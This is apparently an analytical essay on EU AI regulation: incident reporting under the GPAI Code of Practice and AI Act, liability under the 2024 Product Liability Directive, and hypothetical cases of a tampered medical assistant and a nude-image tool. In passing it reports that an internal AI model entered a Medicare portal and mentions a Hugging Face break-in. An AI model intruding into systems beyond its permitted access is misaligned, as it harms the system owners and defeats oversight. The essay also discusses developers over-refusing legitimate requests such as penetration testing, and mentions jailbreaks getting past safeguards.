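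Developers can choose to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Those that sign promise a first report within two days if a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The code also asks developers to model how harm could come about. They identify systemic risks, and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they write scenarios, then use research, past incidents and tests of the model to work out how the model could lead to the harm. They estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and compare the result with limits they have set for themselves.

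SaferAI's ransomware model describes one such pathway, including the attackers, their steps, their chances of success and the resulting losses. The code requires less detail and lets developers give estimates in words, such as "moderate", so one developer might spend months on a calculation while another fills in a grid. SaferAI's numbers were uncertain enough to justify some of this freedom, but a regulator can question a stated probability more easily than the word "moderate".

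The code also specifies who inside a company should answer for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Assigning these roles would help an investigator find out who at a company approved a risky release, but it does not give an injured outsider anyone to sue.

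Some incidents may fall outside these rules too. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may not be reportable. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. This exclusion could cover an internal model like the one that entered the Medicare portal, even though the portal's owners had no protection from it.

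The Commission can still request information from developers. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including how many there had been and where they affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Campaigners and researchers have urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations.

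### Liability for defective software

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets injured people, such as patients, seek compensation, which reports and fines do not provide. It replaces rules from 1985 written with physical goods in mind. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still govern earlier ones.

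Software now counts as a product, whether someone buys it on its own or as part of a machine. Liability does not depend on fault, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* explains. The claimant has to prove only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, so weak security can be a defect. A missing security update can also be a defect if the maker still controlled updates.

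If an attacker exploits a defect, the maker still owes the victim full compensation. The maker can try to recover the money from the attacker, but the victim does not have to wait for that. A court may reduce the payment if the victim's own negligence contributed to the harm, for instance if they ignored an important update.

Proving a defect in a complex AI system could cost more than the claim is worth. Courts can therefore order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses or if the product did not meet safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

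The directive covers three kinds of damage:

- Death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health.
- Damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work.
- Destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

Victims can recover financial losses that result from such damage, including lost wages. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Invasion of privacy, discrimination, damage to reputation and purely financial loss are not enough by themselves for a claim under these rules.

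Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, so it would not help a business in Binance's position. It would not have helped Mercor's contractors either, because an intruder who copies a passport scan does not destroy or corrupt it. EU data protection law allows claims for leaks, but under different conditions.

The directive also exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's defective code into a product, the injured person can sue the company but not the volunteer. LiteLLM's developers sell services around their software, so they might not qualify for the exemption.

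### A hacked medical assistant

Suppose that in January 2027 a company starts selling an AI assistant that recommends drug doses. An attacker gets in through an update channel that the company left unprotected and deletes the allergy warnings. A doctor follows the assistant's advice, and a patient called Maria has a severe reaction and spends two weeks in hospital.

The company must report her injury to the authorities, probably under the medical device rules rather than the AI Act. A tool sold for choosing doses would normally be a medical device, and for such devices Article 73 of the AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The hospital may also have to report the attack under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services. The AI Act's cybersecurity duty does not yet apply to this product.

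Maria can sue the company under the new directive, even though she never used the assistant. Her injury is covered, the open update channel is good evidence of a defect, and the attacker's part in causing the injury does not reduce what the company owes. She could also sue the hospital under national law if its staff had been careless, for example by ignoring a warning about the attack. The directive does not cover the hospital's losses, so the hospital would have to rely on its contract with the company.

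Her position is much weaker if the attacker got in with a password stolen from a doctor. The assistant might have been as secure as anyone could expect, in which case it was not defective and the company owes her nothing under the directive. To get compensation, she would have to show that the hospital was at fault, or find the attacker. If nobody discovers the tampering, she has no claim in practice.

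If Maria had instead asked a general chatbot at home, the rules for medical devices might not apply, because the developer may not have sold it for medical use. If the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk, the developer may have to report her injury under Article 55. Otherwise the developer might not have to report it to anyone. She could still claim under the directive, but the developer would argue that nobody is entitled to expect safe prescriptions from a general chatbot. Courts have not yet had to rule on this argument under the new rules.

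### An image tool used on a stranger

In the second case, a man finds a photograph of Elena, whom he has never met, on her employer's website. He uses an image tool to make a realistic nude picture of her and posts it online. Her colleagues see it. She is humiliated and avoids the office for a month, but no doctor diagnoses an illness.

Probably nobody has to report this incident. An ordinary image tool isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. Even if it were, the European Commission wants reports of fundamental rights infringements only when they are large-scale. Article 55 might apply if a model with systemic risk made the picture, but harm to one victim without a diagnosed illness is unlikely to meet the definition of a serious incident.

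The developer may still have broken the law by offering the tool. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems not intended for this if such images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without much technical work, and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse. The safeguards must take account of foreseeable attempts to get round them, so a jailbreak does not automatically excuse the developer.

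The ban would not cover many of the pictures that Grok made. It applies to pictures that show exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not to realistic pictures of partly undressed people that show neither. If the man had made a picture of Elena in a bikini, the tool's developer would not have broken the ban, even though her colleagues might have treated her just as badly.

The AI Act does not apply to the man either. It prohibits deployers from using AI systems to make such images, but its definition of a deployer excludes people who act in a personal capacity. Criminal law may apply to him. A 2024 directive requires member states to make publishing such images a crime by June 2027 where publication is likely to cause serious harm, and some countries already criminalise it.

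The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover humiliation or damage to reputation, so Elena can't sue the developer under it for those harms. If she developed depression and a doctor diagnosed it, she could try to sue, arguing that a tool without reasonable safeguards lacks the safety the law requires. A breach of the new ban might lead a court to presume a defect, though no court has ruled on whether the ban counts as a product safety rule for this purpose. The developer would reply that a product isn't defective merely because someone used it to abuse a stranger. The directive treats some misuse as foreseeable, but its examples are closer to misuse by a distracted worker or a child than to deliberate abuse.

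That leaves national laws on privacy and personal image, which the ban expressly preserves, and data protection law. She can sue the man under these laws if she can find him and he can pay. Her chances against the developer vary from country to country. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, including discrimination claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

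The size of the gap therefore depends on a medical diagnosis. If the company breaks the ban, it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Elena receives none of this money, which goes into the EU budget if the Commission's AI Office imposes the fine.

### Whether makers should answer for misuse

X held that users are responsible for what they ask Grok to make. There is a good principle behind this, since people usually blame whoever does harm on purpose, and courts seldom make a knife manufacturer pay for a stabbing. In this case, the man chose Elena, wrote the request and posted the picture.

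The comparison with knives works better for some AI systems than for others. A manufacturer has no control over a knife once it is sold. The developer of a hosted chatbot runs every request on its own computers and can refuse it, close the account or change the system quickly. A developer who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download is much more like the knife manufacturer, because they can't take the model back. Under the ban, which corrections are reasonable depends on how the developer released the system.

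A better argument for holding developers responsible is that they can prevent harm. Elena could have protected herself only by staying off her employer's website, and the police can act only after the picture exists, but a developer can protect everyone at once. X showed this in January, when it quickly reduced the share of revealing images that Grok produced. Developers also earn money from their users and, unlike most offenders, can afford to pay. If they bore some of the cost of misuse, they would have more reason to fix a problem before a newspaper found it.

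But if developers could be sued for every intrusion, they might refuse too many requests, turning away penetration testers as well as intruders. They might also monitor their users more closely. Large developers could absorb the legal costs, while small ones might leave the market. Some offenders would switch to other tools, so liability might help victims less than it harms developers.

These objections apply mostly to holding developers responsible for all misuse, which the ban does not do. Whether a developer has broken the law depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable and whether the safeguards were reasonable. A developer with good safeguards doesn't break the law when one determined user gets past them. The European Union relies on this limit to justify the ban's restrictions on free expression and business. However, small developers will have little idea what "reasonable" means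 until regulators have decided some cases.

The same test would be a fair basis for compensation. If a developer broke the ban, the people in the pictures could claim compensation from it even if they had not become ill. Germany already lets people seek damages when someone breaks a law meant to protect them, and its courts may decide that the ban is such a law. Extending that right across the EU would cost careful developers little, because it would apply only to companies that had broken the ban.
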